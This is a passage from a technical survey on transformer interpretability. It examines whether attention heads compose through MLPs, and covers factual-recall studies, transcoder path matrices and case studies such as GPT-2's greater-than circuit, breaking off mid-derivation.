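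Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and argue that Qwen models work differently from GPT models. They corrupted the subject with noise and then restored one component at a time at its last token. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLPs helped most. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. The researchers then kept the most important layers of each type in their corrupted state and measured how much of the recovery was lost:

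| Model | Attention corrupted | MLPs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLPs matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues considered the test unreliable for attention because information can bypass a blocked layer. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, removing early attention in the Qwen models substantially reduced the number of related words the models produced. They conclude that these models store many facts in attention layers.

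Their results are also compatible with a head → MLP → head path. If early heads gather the parts of a name and MLPs then look it up, removing either the heads or the MLPs should stop recall. So an important early attention layer could be storing facts or supplying the MLPs with their input. Freezing the MLPs while patching an early head would help distinguish these explanations.

Even in GPT-style recall, this is unlikely to be the only route. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Showing that one of them passes through an MLP does not establish how much of the total it contributes.

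### Questions with two steps

An MLP between heads is more useful when a question has two steps, because the answer to the first step becomes the input to a second lookup. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They approximated the model's MLPs with a type of transcoder with 30 million features and found a group of features for Texas that connects Dallas to Austin.

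They checked this in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore has a causal effect, although the model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses it.

The experiment shows that MLP features for the intermediate answer influence the final answer, but not which heads come before and after those features. Its method, attribution graphs, connects features to one another while holding attention patterns fixed, so it cannot show a Texas feature changing where a later head attends. Franco and colleagues' trace of almost the same prompt in Gemma-2 2B identifies heads before and after the MLP, but not what caused the MLP to respond. The two studies complement each other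 well, but they concern different models and don't together measure one complete route.

Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the cases they present are a biased sample. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases show what a model can do without establishing how often it does it.

#### Measuring the link from MLPs to heads

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, covered more prompts and put a number on how strongly individual MLP neurons feed later heads. They applied their method, logit flow, to 889 one-step questions such as "Mozart's mother is" in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method first finds the 300 "attention neurons" (single dimensions of a head's value computation) that most increase the probability of the answer. It then gives each earlier MLP neuron the score

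$$\sum_{a} I_a \,(w_a \cdot n)$$

where $n$ is the vector that the MLP neuron writes on that prompt, $w_a$ is the input direction of attention neuron $a$, and $I_a$ is the importance of that attention neuron. The score is high if the MLP neuron writes in directions that activate important parts of later heads.

The high-scoring MLP neurons tended to be just before the important attention layers, in two rounds. In the first round, at the name, MLPs in lower layers add information about the person and heads extract it. In the second, at the relation ("mother") and the last token, deeper MLPs and heads combine this information with the relation to produce the answer. This order is consistent with head → MLP → head composition, because heads in the first round could supply input to MLPs in the second. But the score measures only the link from an MLP to a head's values, not to its queries or keys,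 and it doesn't show what activated the MLP neuron.

Failures on two-step questions are another clue. Yu and colleagues examined 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where every answer is a person. The model gave the correct answer 52.3% of the time and stopped at the intermediate person, such as the mother, 42.4% of the time. The other 5.3% of the time, it answered as if the question had skipped a step, for example by naming Mozart's own spouse.

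Their explanation depends on the order of the layers. The model stores basic information about a person mainly in layers 7 to 20 and combines it with a relation in layers 20 to 31. In the failed cases, heads extract the intermediate person only around layer 28. The MLPs that could supply information about that person are in earlier layers, so they can't use what the heads extract. The few remaining layers strengthen the intermediate answer more than the final one.

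To address this, Yu and colleagues added a form of attention that lets lower layers use states from higher layers at other positions. Accuracy improved in four models on five reasoning datasets. This fits the idea that a head's output needs to pass through more layers before the model can complete the second step. But the added attention could help for other reasons, and those layers contain both heads and MLPs. The second step can also end with an MLP that writes the answer directly (head → MLP → output).

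#### Studies of the heads alone

Work on larger models has focused on the heads that carry the intermediate answer. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, studied two-step questions in five languages in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They looked for heads that matter when the model has to infer the intermediate answer but not when the question includes it. They found 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that matter in all five languages, out of 5,120 in each model.

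Replacing the outputs of these heads with averages raised the loss on the correct answer by 1.68 to 2.07 in Llama and by 0.84 to 1.15 in Qwen, depending on the language. This was 39 to 89 times the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. Strengthening the heads also corrected the answers to up to 51.7% of the questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language.

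These heads could well be the receivers in a head → MLP → head route, because they carry an answer that the model has already worked out. The experiment does not isolate the MLPs that may have produced that answer. The study locates the cross-lingual signal in attention because the results of patching attention varied more between language pairs, while the results of patching MLPs were almost the same for every pair. But an MLP step shared by all languages would produce the same uniform results, so the experiment does not show that the MLPs are unimportant.

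Two other studies have similar gaps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) intervened on heads in 100 multi-step cases and found that heads that restore the intermediate answer tend to come earlier than heads that restore the final one. MLPs between these heads could play a role, but the experiment did not test them. *ACE* (2025) describes multi-step recall in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B as a sequence in which "query" neurons activate "value" neurons, but does not measure how much of any connection between two heads runs through MLPs.

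### Composition through queries

Most of the evidence from factual recall concerns values, with MLPs preparing a fact that a later head copies. For queries, the best-studied example suggests direct composition but isn't conclusive.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The paper reports that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

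To test how the query forms, the researchers used the output vector for each token in the vocabulary as a query and the first MLP's output for each token as a key. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest attention score was between the token and itself. They also tested this on real text by keeping the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 95.2% of the head's effect.

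Head 10.7 therefore responds largely to a prediction already in the residual stream, which another head can write there directly. In the IOI task, the name movers write the name they attend to as such a prediction, and McDougall and colleagues report that the name movers entirely control the negative heads, which include 10.7. No MLP has to convert the signal, so a residual-only path from name mover 9.9 to 10.7 is plausible. The narrow channels from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers in *Talking Heads* are also consistent with a direct route.

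The direct route is plausible, but this evidence doesn't measure its share of the composition. The prediction in the residual stream is the sum of contributions from heads and MLPs, and the layer 9 MLP could strengthen or weaken what head 9.9 writes. The query also contains more than the prediction. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the parts of the query that correspond to predicted tokens, they preserved less of the later head's effect than when they restricted which tokens it could attend to. They also used the first MLP for the keys, but this isn't evidence that MLPs mediate composition between heads, because they treated that MLP as part of the token embedding.

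Some methods measure the direct part of the composition between heads but do not separate out the rest. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) writes a head's query as the sum of the direct contributions of earlier heads and a remainder, which contains the embedding and all MLP outputs. The remainder therefore combines any influence an earlier head has through an MLP with everything else the MLPs do.

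### When a direct explanation falls short

Work on models without MLPs shows why MLPs don't necessarily account for the part of a behaviour that direct connections between a few heads leave unexplained.

Researchers tested the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used causal scrubbing, which replaces everything irrelevant under an explanation with values from unrelated text and measures how well the model still performs. Replacing the induction heads' outputs entirely raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction tends to help. The percentages below show how much of this increase each explanation avoids.

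| Assumed sources of the induction heads' inputs | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys from the previous-token head, queries and values from the current token's embedding | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also other first-layer heads, with their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also heads that attend to copies of the current token, and exceptions in the previous-token head's attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

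The simple account recovered only 35%, but none of the missing 65% could come from an MLP, because the model had none. Most of it came from other first-layer heads, from tokens further back and from variations in attention that the simple account ignored. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar gap in their attention-only model. Treating the queries as a function of the current token alone recovered about half, although the remaining influences were ordinary connections between heads.

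Likewise, if a direct account of an induction head in GPT-2 small explained only 35% of its effect, an analyst would first have to check other heads and positions before attributing the rest to MLPs.

A task that a large model solves by composing heads may not require MLPs. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, a one-layer model with two heads learned a symbolic version of IOI perfectly. A two-layer model with one head per layer passed information from the first head to the second mainly through queries and keys. The task had only six names and 60 possible sequences, all of which were in the training data. The result shows that the basic task does not require MLPs, but GPT-2 small may still use them for it.

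### Whether "often" is justified

No study appears to have measured how often composition runs through MLPs across a broad sample of head pairs. *Beyond Importance* (2026) comes close in one respect, since it distinguishes a route that skips the later layers of GPT-2 small from routes that pass through them. But it traces how an early residual stream affects the model's output, not how one head affects another.

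The published examples cannot replace a survey because researchers did not choose them at random. The athlete task was always likely to need a nonlinear lookup, and Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and has an interpretable solution. Detailed circuit studies also cover only a small fraction of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small.

A random sample of 400 connections would be enough to estimate the proportion that run mainly through MLPs to within about five percentage points. The sample should include only connections with a measurable effect at the receiver's input. This effect should be measured with the MLPs both frozen and recomputed, because the direct and MLP routes can cancel. The survey should use ordinary text as well as specialised tasks. Reporting the result both per connection and weighted by effect size would show whether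 a few strong connections dominate.

Until someone does this, the word "often" is reasonable for one kind of behaviour, recalling facts about names that span several tokens. The stages of this recall are well documented in Pythia, and results from GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2 are consistent with them. Two-step recall probably also uses routes from head to head through MLPs, although the experiments have not yet followed one signal along a whole route. For heads in general, the evidence supports neither "often" nor "rarely". Many of the connections that people call direct come from path patching with recomputed MLPs, so how much of each connection runs through MLPs is also unknown.

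## Describing a head-to-MLP-to-head path with transcoders

Transcoders make it possible to describe a path through an MLP from weights, much as a matrix product describes the residual-only path. They divide the MLP's computation among many features. Each feature adds one fixed matrix to the path, and the prompt determines which of these matrices apply.

### How a transcoder works

A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP layer. It gets the same input as the MLP and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, and only a few of them are active on any one token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. In the same year, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, proposed the same design.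 A transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$
$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector $f_{enc}$, a row of $W_{enc}$, determines which inputs activate it. When active, the feature adds its decoder vector $f_{dec}$, a column of $W_{dec}$, to the output, scaled by its activation. The transcoders for GPT-2 small each have 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the MLP.

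Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises differences between the two outputs. The second is the sum of all activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most activations to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy of the MLP. In one transcoder for the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an average of 44 out of 32,768 features were active on each token. For models of this size, Dunefsky and colleagues trained on 60 million tokens of web text, and each run took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU.

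A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same equations as a transcoder but learns to reproduce its own input. It can therefore break a vector into features, but it does not describe how a layer turns one vector into another. To check whether transcoder features are as easy to understand as SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

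### A fixed weight between two features

Take a feature $i$ in one layer and a feature $i'$ in a later one, at the same token. The first feature adds its decoder vector, times its activation, to the residual stream. The second takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. The first feature therefore contributes

$$z_i(x)\,\big(f_{dec,i} \cdot f_{enc,i'}\big)$$

to the input of the second. The activation $z_i(x)$ changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5. Dunefsky and colleagues call the dot product the input-invariant part of the connection, and Ge and colleagues call the same property "edge invariance".

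No fixed weight connects an SAE feature before an MLP to one after it. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP helps activate a feature after it. Patching can establish this link on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether the Polish feature sometimes has none.

The reason is that the link runs through all the neurons of the MLP. Let $d$ be the decoder vector of the feature before the MLP and $e$ the encoder vector of the feature after it. For a small change in the first feature's activation, the strength of the link is

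$$\sum_n (e \cdot w_{out,n})\,(w_{in,n} \cdot d)\;\sigma'(w_{in,n} \cdot x + b_n)$$

where $w_{in,n}$ and $w_{out,n}$ are the input and output vectors of neuron $n$, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function. The slope depends on $x$ and can differ for every neuron. Suppose that only two ReLU neurons matter, and that one contributes +1 and the other −1. The strength of the link is then +1 if the context activates only the first neuron, −1 if it activates only the second, and 0 if it activates both. No single number describes the link. In a transcoder, one unit both detects the pattern and writes the output, so each path through the layer has only one switch.

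*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead tries to simplify the links between SAE features. It trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and the training favors SAEs in which each output feature depends on only a few input features. This leaves fewer links, but their strengths are still derivatives, which can change with the input.

### The path from one head to the next

The same reasoning gives the path from a sender $s$ through an MLP to a receiver $r$. Suppose the sender attends from position $p$ to position $j$ with weight $A^s$, and the receiver later attends from position $i$ to position $p$ with weight $A^r$. A transcoder replaces the MLP between them. Leaving out layer normalisation for now, the steps for one feature $k$ are:

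1. The sender writes $A^s W_{OV}^s x_j$ at position $p$.
2. The feature takes the dot product of this vector with its encoder vector, so its input rises by $A^s f_{enc,k}^\top W_{OV}^s x_j$. One can also see this as pulling the encoder vector back through the sender, which gives the direction $(W_{OV}^s)^\top f_{enc,k}$. The feature's input then depends on how far $x_j$ points in that direction.
3. If the feature is active, it multiplies this number by its decoder vector $f_{dec,k}$ and adds the result to the stream.
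4. The receiver multiplies what it finds at $p$ by $A^r W_{OV}^r$ and writes it at position $i$.

Together, these steps multiply $x_j$ by the two attention weights and by the matrix

$$P_k = W_{OV}^r \, f_{dec,k}\, f_{enc,k}^\top \, W_{OV}^s$$

This matrix has rank one, because it is a column vector times a row vector. It responds to a single direction in the sender's input and writes a single direction in the receiver's output, as each component in the singular value decomposition of *Talking Heads* does. Adding the residual-only path and all the active features gives the full V-composition between the two heads:

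$$A^r A^s \; W_{OV}^r \Big( I + \sum_{k \in S(x)} f_{dec,k}\, f_{enc,k}^\top \Big) W_{OV}^s \; x_j$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual-only path, and $S(x)$ is the set of features that are active at position $p$.

$P_k$ follows from Dunefsky and colleagues' method, although they do not write it out. The method starts at a later feature and works backwards. At each head, they multiply the current vector by the attention weight and the transposed OV matrix. At each transcoder feature, they replace the current vector $f'$ with $(f' \cdot f_{dec})\,f_{enc}$. Applying these steps to the receiver, the feature and then the sender amounts to multiplying by $P_k$.

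The model's weights fix every $P_k$, but the attention weights, the set of active features and the layer norm scales depend on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues treat layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they measure on the given prompt. The constants for the sender and receiver rescale the whole expression, while the MLP's constant rescales only the sum over features and so changes the balance between the direct and MLP-mediated parts.

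For K-composition, replacing $W_{OV}^r$ with $W_{QK}^r$ gives the change in the attention score before the softmax. The connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 has 24,576 such matrices, one for each feature in the layer 4 transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues do not calculate these matrices because they take the attention weights as given. Ge and colleagues use similar fixed coefficients to find which pairs of features make one token attend to another.

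To find the strongest candidates for a pair of heads, an analyst can rank the features by $P_k$, the length of $W_{OV}^r f_{dec,k}$ times the length of $(W_{OV}^s)^\top f_{enc,k}$. This needs only two matrix products for the whole transcoder. Ranking by either length alone is unreliable, because doubling a feature's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector changes both lengths but not the transcoder's output. As with composition scores, a large $P_k$ doesn't show that the model uses the path, because the feature may rarely be active.

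A path through one feature in each of two MLPs still has rank one, but it is also multiplied by the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second feature's encoder vector. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of MLPs between the heads. Heads 3.0 and 7.9 have four MLPs between them, so there are about $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ possible paths through features. If 40 features were active in each layer on a given prompt, about 2.8 million of these paths would be in use. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore search step by step and keep only the paths with the largest contributions at each step.

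### Translating a path into tokens

A direction in the residual stream has no obvious meaning, so the next step is to find which tokens' embeddings point in that direction. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They call the result a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

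De-embedding also works for a direction that the analyst has pulled back through a head. The de-embedding scores of $(W_{OV}^s)^\top f_{enc,k}$ show which tokens would activate the feature most if the sender attended to them. Raw embeddings can be a poor guide to what later heads read, so Dunefsky and colleagues often find the features of the first MLP's transcoder that have the strongest fixed connections to the direction, and then de-embed those features. This works well because most of these early features respond to a single token.

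With 50,000 tokens and 24,576 features per layer, some scores will be high by chance. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (*Circuit Insights*, 2025) automated the procedure with two safeguards. They keep a connection between features only if its strength is more than three standard deviations above the mean. They then run the model on the candidate tokens and discard any that do not activate the feature, because they found that strong connections in the weights do not always hold across contexts.

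### The toy example in other contexts

The made-up network from the section on splitting effects shows how a fixed weight can have different effects in different contexts. The receiver's query is $q = a + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + c - 1)$, where $a$ is the sender's output and $c$ comes from the context. We can treat the single neuron as a transcoder feature. Its input rises by 1 for each unit of $a$, and the query rises by 2 for each unit of the feature's activation, so the path's weight is 2 in every context.

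The table shows the effect of patching $a$ from 1 to 0. The last column follows the attribution method, multiplying the fixed weight by the sender's original output if the feature is active on the original prompt.

| $c$ | Activation before | Activation after | Fall in the MLP's contribution | Attribution to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
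| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At $c = 0$, the feature is inactive in both runs, so the path has no effect. At $c = 1$ and $c = 2$, the fixed weight predicts the effect exactly. At $c = 0.5$, the feature switches off halfway through the patch and the rest of the patch changes nothing, so the attribution is twice the measured effect. The attribution also exceeds the MLP's total contribution to the query, which is 1, because the method also assigns 1 to the context and −2 to the bias.

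So the fixed weight limits the effect but does not determine it. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, and never in the opposite direction. On every prompt, if the attention weights and layer norm scales stay the same, the effect through one feature lies between zero and the fixed weight times the change in the sender's output. This bound does not hold for transcoders that set activations below a threshold to zero or keep only the largest ones, because a small change in input can then make an activation jump.

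For a whole MLP, the limits are less informative. If one feature has a fixed weight of +5 and another has −4, a unit change in the sender can change the receiver's input by −4 to +5, depending on which features are active. The more features are involved, the less we can learn from the weights without a prompt.

### What transcoders add to neurons

Nothing in the derivation of $P_k$ requires the transcoder to be sparse. An ordinary MLP is also a sum of units, each with one input vector and one output vector, so every neuron $n$ gives a fixed rank-one matrix as well:

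$$W_{OV}^r \, w_{out,n}\, w_{in,n}^\top \, W_{OV}^s$$

This conclusion follows directly from the form of the MLP, though neither Dunefsky and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues draw it. Ge and colleagues note that transcoders and MLPs have similar architectures, and say the key difference is the interpretable features that transcoders gain from sparsity. They also write that there are no invariant edges through an MLP. That is true of links between SAE features, which pass through many neurons at once, but not of paths through individual neurons.

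The type of MLP makes some difference. GPT-2 uses GeLU, whose slope varies smoothly between about −0.13 and 1.13, so a neuron can be partly on and the limits on its effect are slightly wider. Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that such a neuron behaves approximately like a pair of features with one encoder vector each, but only when it is strongly active. In gated models, a transcoder gives a simpler factorisation than the neurons do.

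In GPT-2 and Pythia, the main benefit of transcoders must be that they give fewer terms that are easier to interpret. For a single token, there are clearly fewer terms, since almost all of the 3,072 GeLU neurons in a GPT-2 layer have a nonzero output, while typically only a few dozen transcoder features are active. But many of those neurons may contribute very little. It is less clear that the terms are easier to interpret, because the interpretability test by Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs, not with neurons.

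More recent work suggests that neurons are a stronger alternative than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They selected neurons by tracing credit backwards through a linearised copy of the model. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely, so these circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. The team also traced the Dallas–Texas–Austin question, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with transcoders, and picked out groups for Texas, for capitals and for the other steps among 257 important neurons. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

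Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, using 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were near copies of single neurons, with similar encoder and decoder vectors. These "neuron features" made up a small part of most transcoders but accounted for around half or more of all activations in late layers.

One of their tests compared the transcoder's Jacobian, which describes its response to a small change in input, with the Jacobian of the real MLP. The transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of $f_{dec}\, f_{enc}^\top$ over the active features. The same sum appears between the two OV matrices in the formula for V-composition, so the test bears directly on the path matrices. In layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match up to scale. The neuron features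 alone also reached about 0.3, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

A path matrix for a neuron feature is therefore more likely to describe something the model does than a path matrix for another kind of feature. However, the test covers only small changes, and patching a head can be a large change. The other features might better predict the effect of patching.

Fixed weights can also differ between two transcoders for the same MLP. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most features in one had no close match in the other. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and almost half of those were neuron features. An analyst who finds an important path through a feature should check whether the path also appears in a second transcoder. A path through a neuron doesn't have this problem, because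 the neuron is part of the model.

Transcoder features represent some specific patterns better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each one, looked at the text that most activated the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron. The transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but less so at lower activations. However, a model that ran on only its most active neurons, with a trained linear correction, predicted the original model's output better than one that ran on transcoders.

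Transcoder features may therefore be worth the approximation when the aim is to describe an MLP-mediated path in terms a person can read, especially for specific patterns such as phrases. They are not needed just to have fixed terms, because the neurons already provide those.

### Identifying features without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether their circuits are informative by trying to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. They chose nine features from the layer 8 transcoder of GPT-2 small. They could look at activations, attributions and fixed weights, but could refer to prompts and tokens only by number. In seven of the nine studies, they also could not look at which first-layer features were active, since these can reveal the text.

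Feature 355 is the example they describe in most detail. It was strongly active at token 37 of one prompt, and the search for the most important paths led to four tokens:

- At token 37 itself, two first-layer features had semicolons as their top de-embeddings. A layer 6 feature also contributed, and its strongest fixed connections were to the same two features.
- At token 36, a first-layer feature had years such as 1973 and 1971 as its top de-embeddings.
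- At token 35, a layer 6 feature had its strongest fixed connections to two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English ones.
- At token 31, a first-layer feature stood for an opening bracket.

The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature for words such as "Retrieved" and "Springer". When they finally looked at the text, they found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in the first prompt, and the other top examples also fit their guess. Many of the examples had a comma before the year, which the researchers had not inferred from the circuits, but the feature was about equally active with and without it.

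The results of all nine studies were:

| Feature | Guess | What activates it | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | As guessed | Success |
| 1447 | The word "All" | As guessed | Success |
| 6569 | People saying things in an interview | As guessed | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | As guessed | Success |
| 6414 | Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | As guessed | Success |
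| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader kind of context | Failure |
| 9030 | Biology as a field of study | Scientific fields in general | Failure |

Five successes out of nine is a good result for a method that doesn't involve looking at the text, although one of them is a feature that nobody could interpret. The sample is small and comes from a single layer.

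Feature 235 had an activation of 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction. The circuit for feature 479 depended heavily on attention to earlier tokens. When the researchers pulled the feature back through head 8.5 and then head 7.5, the strongest connections were to words such as "spree", "amounts" and "massive", which they found inconclusive. They note that directions pulled back through attention heads were generally harder to interpret, which is a concern here because a path between heads always involves at least two of them.

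### The greater-than circuit

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to give a war an end year later than its start year. This task is a different kind of test because its circuit is known. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured the total probability of valid two-digit endings minus that of all the others. The difference averaged 81.7%, so the model strongly prefers valid years. In their circuit, attention heads bring the start year to the final token, where the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of later years.

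Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the layer 10 MLP with a transcoder. They ran the model on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the features whose activations varied most. To find what activates these features, they calculated the fixed connection from each feature $i$ of the first MLP, through head 9.1, to each selected feature $j$:

$$f_{enc,j}^\top \; W_{OV}^{9.1} \; f_{dec,i}$$

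The strongest connections led to first-layer features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embeddings. This is striking because the calculation uses no prompt, and only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. Of these features, the three that varied most responded to start years in a certain range and raised the scores of the years that follow.

Dunefsky and colleagues think this confirms the original circuit, but the two accounts differ somewhat. Hanna and colleagues traced the influence of head 9.1 to the layer 9 MLP, and found that the layer 10 MLP relied heavily on the MLPs before it. The fixed weights show that head 9.1 can pass the start year directly to the layer 10 MLP, but not how much of the year information takes this route rather than going through the layer 9 MLP first.

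#### The comparison with neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the transcoder's features and the MLP's own neurons by how much their activations varied across the prompts. They then kept only the top $k$ features or neurons of layer 10, set the others to zero and measured the probability difference. When $k$ was below 24, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and matching that took many more neurons.

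Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, sharply reduced performance. This feature raises the scores of all years by about the same amount, so it doesn't help separate valid years from invalid ones. Without it, the transcoder did well again but never fully matched the original model.

This result supports the claim that transcoders give fewer terms, with two reservations. The researchers removed the harmful feature after seeing its effect, which an analyst who doesn't know the right answer couldn't do. They also selected neurons by variance, and feature 5315 shows that a unit can vary a lot without being useful. Arora and colleagues found that the size of a neuron circuit depends considerably on how one selects the neurons, so a better ranking might have reduced the transcoder's advantage here.

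### The missing half of the path

Both case studies follow a path from an MLP through a head to another MLP, so the head's OV matrix sits between two feature vectors and the result is a single number for each pair of features. In a path from a head through an MLP to another head, the feature sits between two OV matrices, and the result is the matrix $P_k$. Both calculations use feature vectors and OV matrices, but the case studies do not test a complete head-to-MLP-to-head path. In the greater-than circuit, the link from head 9.1 to the layer 10 MLP could be the first half of one, but the features that Dunefsky and colleagues studied affect the output directly.

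Ge and colleagues come closer to tracing one head's effect on another. On a prompt in which "WebM" occurs twice, induction head 5.1 attends from the second "Web" to the first "M" and copies it. Ge and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The top pairs combined a feature for "Web" at the current token with a feature for "Web" at the previous token. The previous-token feature came from the attention output of layer 2, mainly from head 2.2, which they take to be a previous-token head. This connection between the heads is K-composition along the residual-only path. The example covers only one prompt, but it shows that feature-level tracing can also reveal when a connection bypasses the MLPs.

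The citation circuit would be a good place to look for a complete MLP-mediated path. The layer 6 surname feature contributes from an earlier token, so a head in a later layer must carry its signal to the semicolon, and Dunefsky and colleagues identify head 7.7 as an important carrier from that token. Surnames often span several tokens, so an earlier head may help activate the feature by bringing their parts together. One could test this by pulling the feature's encoder vector back through the heads of layers 0 to 6 and looking for strong connections to parts of names. Patching the best candidate twice, first with the layer 6 MLP recomputed and then with it frozen, would show whether the original model uses the path.

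## Where the input-invariant account stops

A path matrix $P_k$ from a transcoder is the same for every prompt, but the path works only if the heads attend to the right positions, feature $k$ is active, and the transcoder responds to the sender as the real MLP does. The weights don't guarantee any of these conditions. Each problem has partial remedies, but most of them make the analysis depend on prompts again.

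### Why a head attends where it does

Dunefsky and colleagues treat attention patterns as fixed, which they list as a limitation of their method. The method can therefore describe V-composition but not Q- or K-composition, so it leaves out much of what head circuits do, including how the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention in the IOI task.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in its *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. The nodes of a graph include the tokens, the transcoder features active on that prompt, and the likely outputs. An edge between two features is the first feature's activation times a weight, which is summed over all the routes between them through the residual stream and attention heads, with the attention patterns held fixed.

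One test prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from features for "Sally" to the output "Sally". It shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because the word occurred earlier. It leaves out the induction step, in which heads pick out "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by splitting the attention score into pairs of features. They write the stream at the query position as a sum of feature vectors $d_a$ with activations $z_a$, and the stream at the key position as a sum of vectors $d_b$ with activations $z'_b$. The score before the softmax is then

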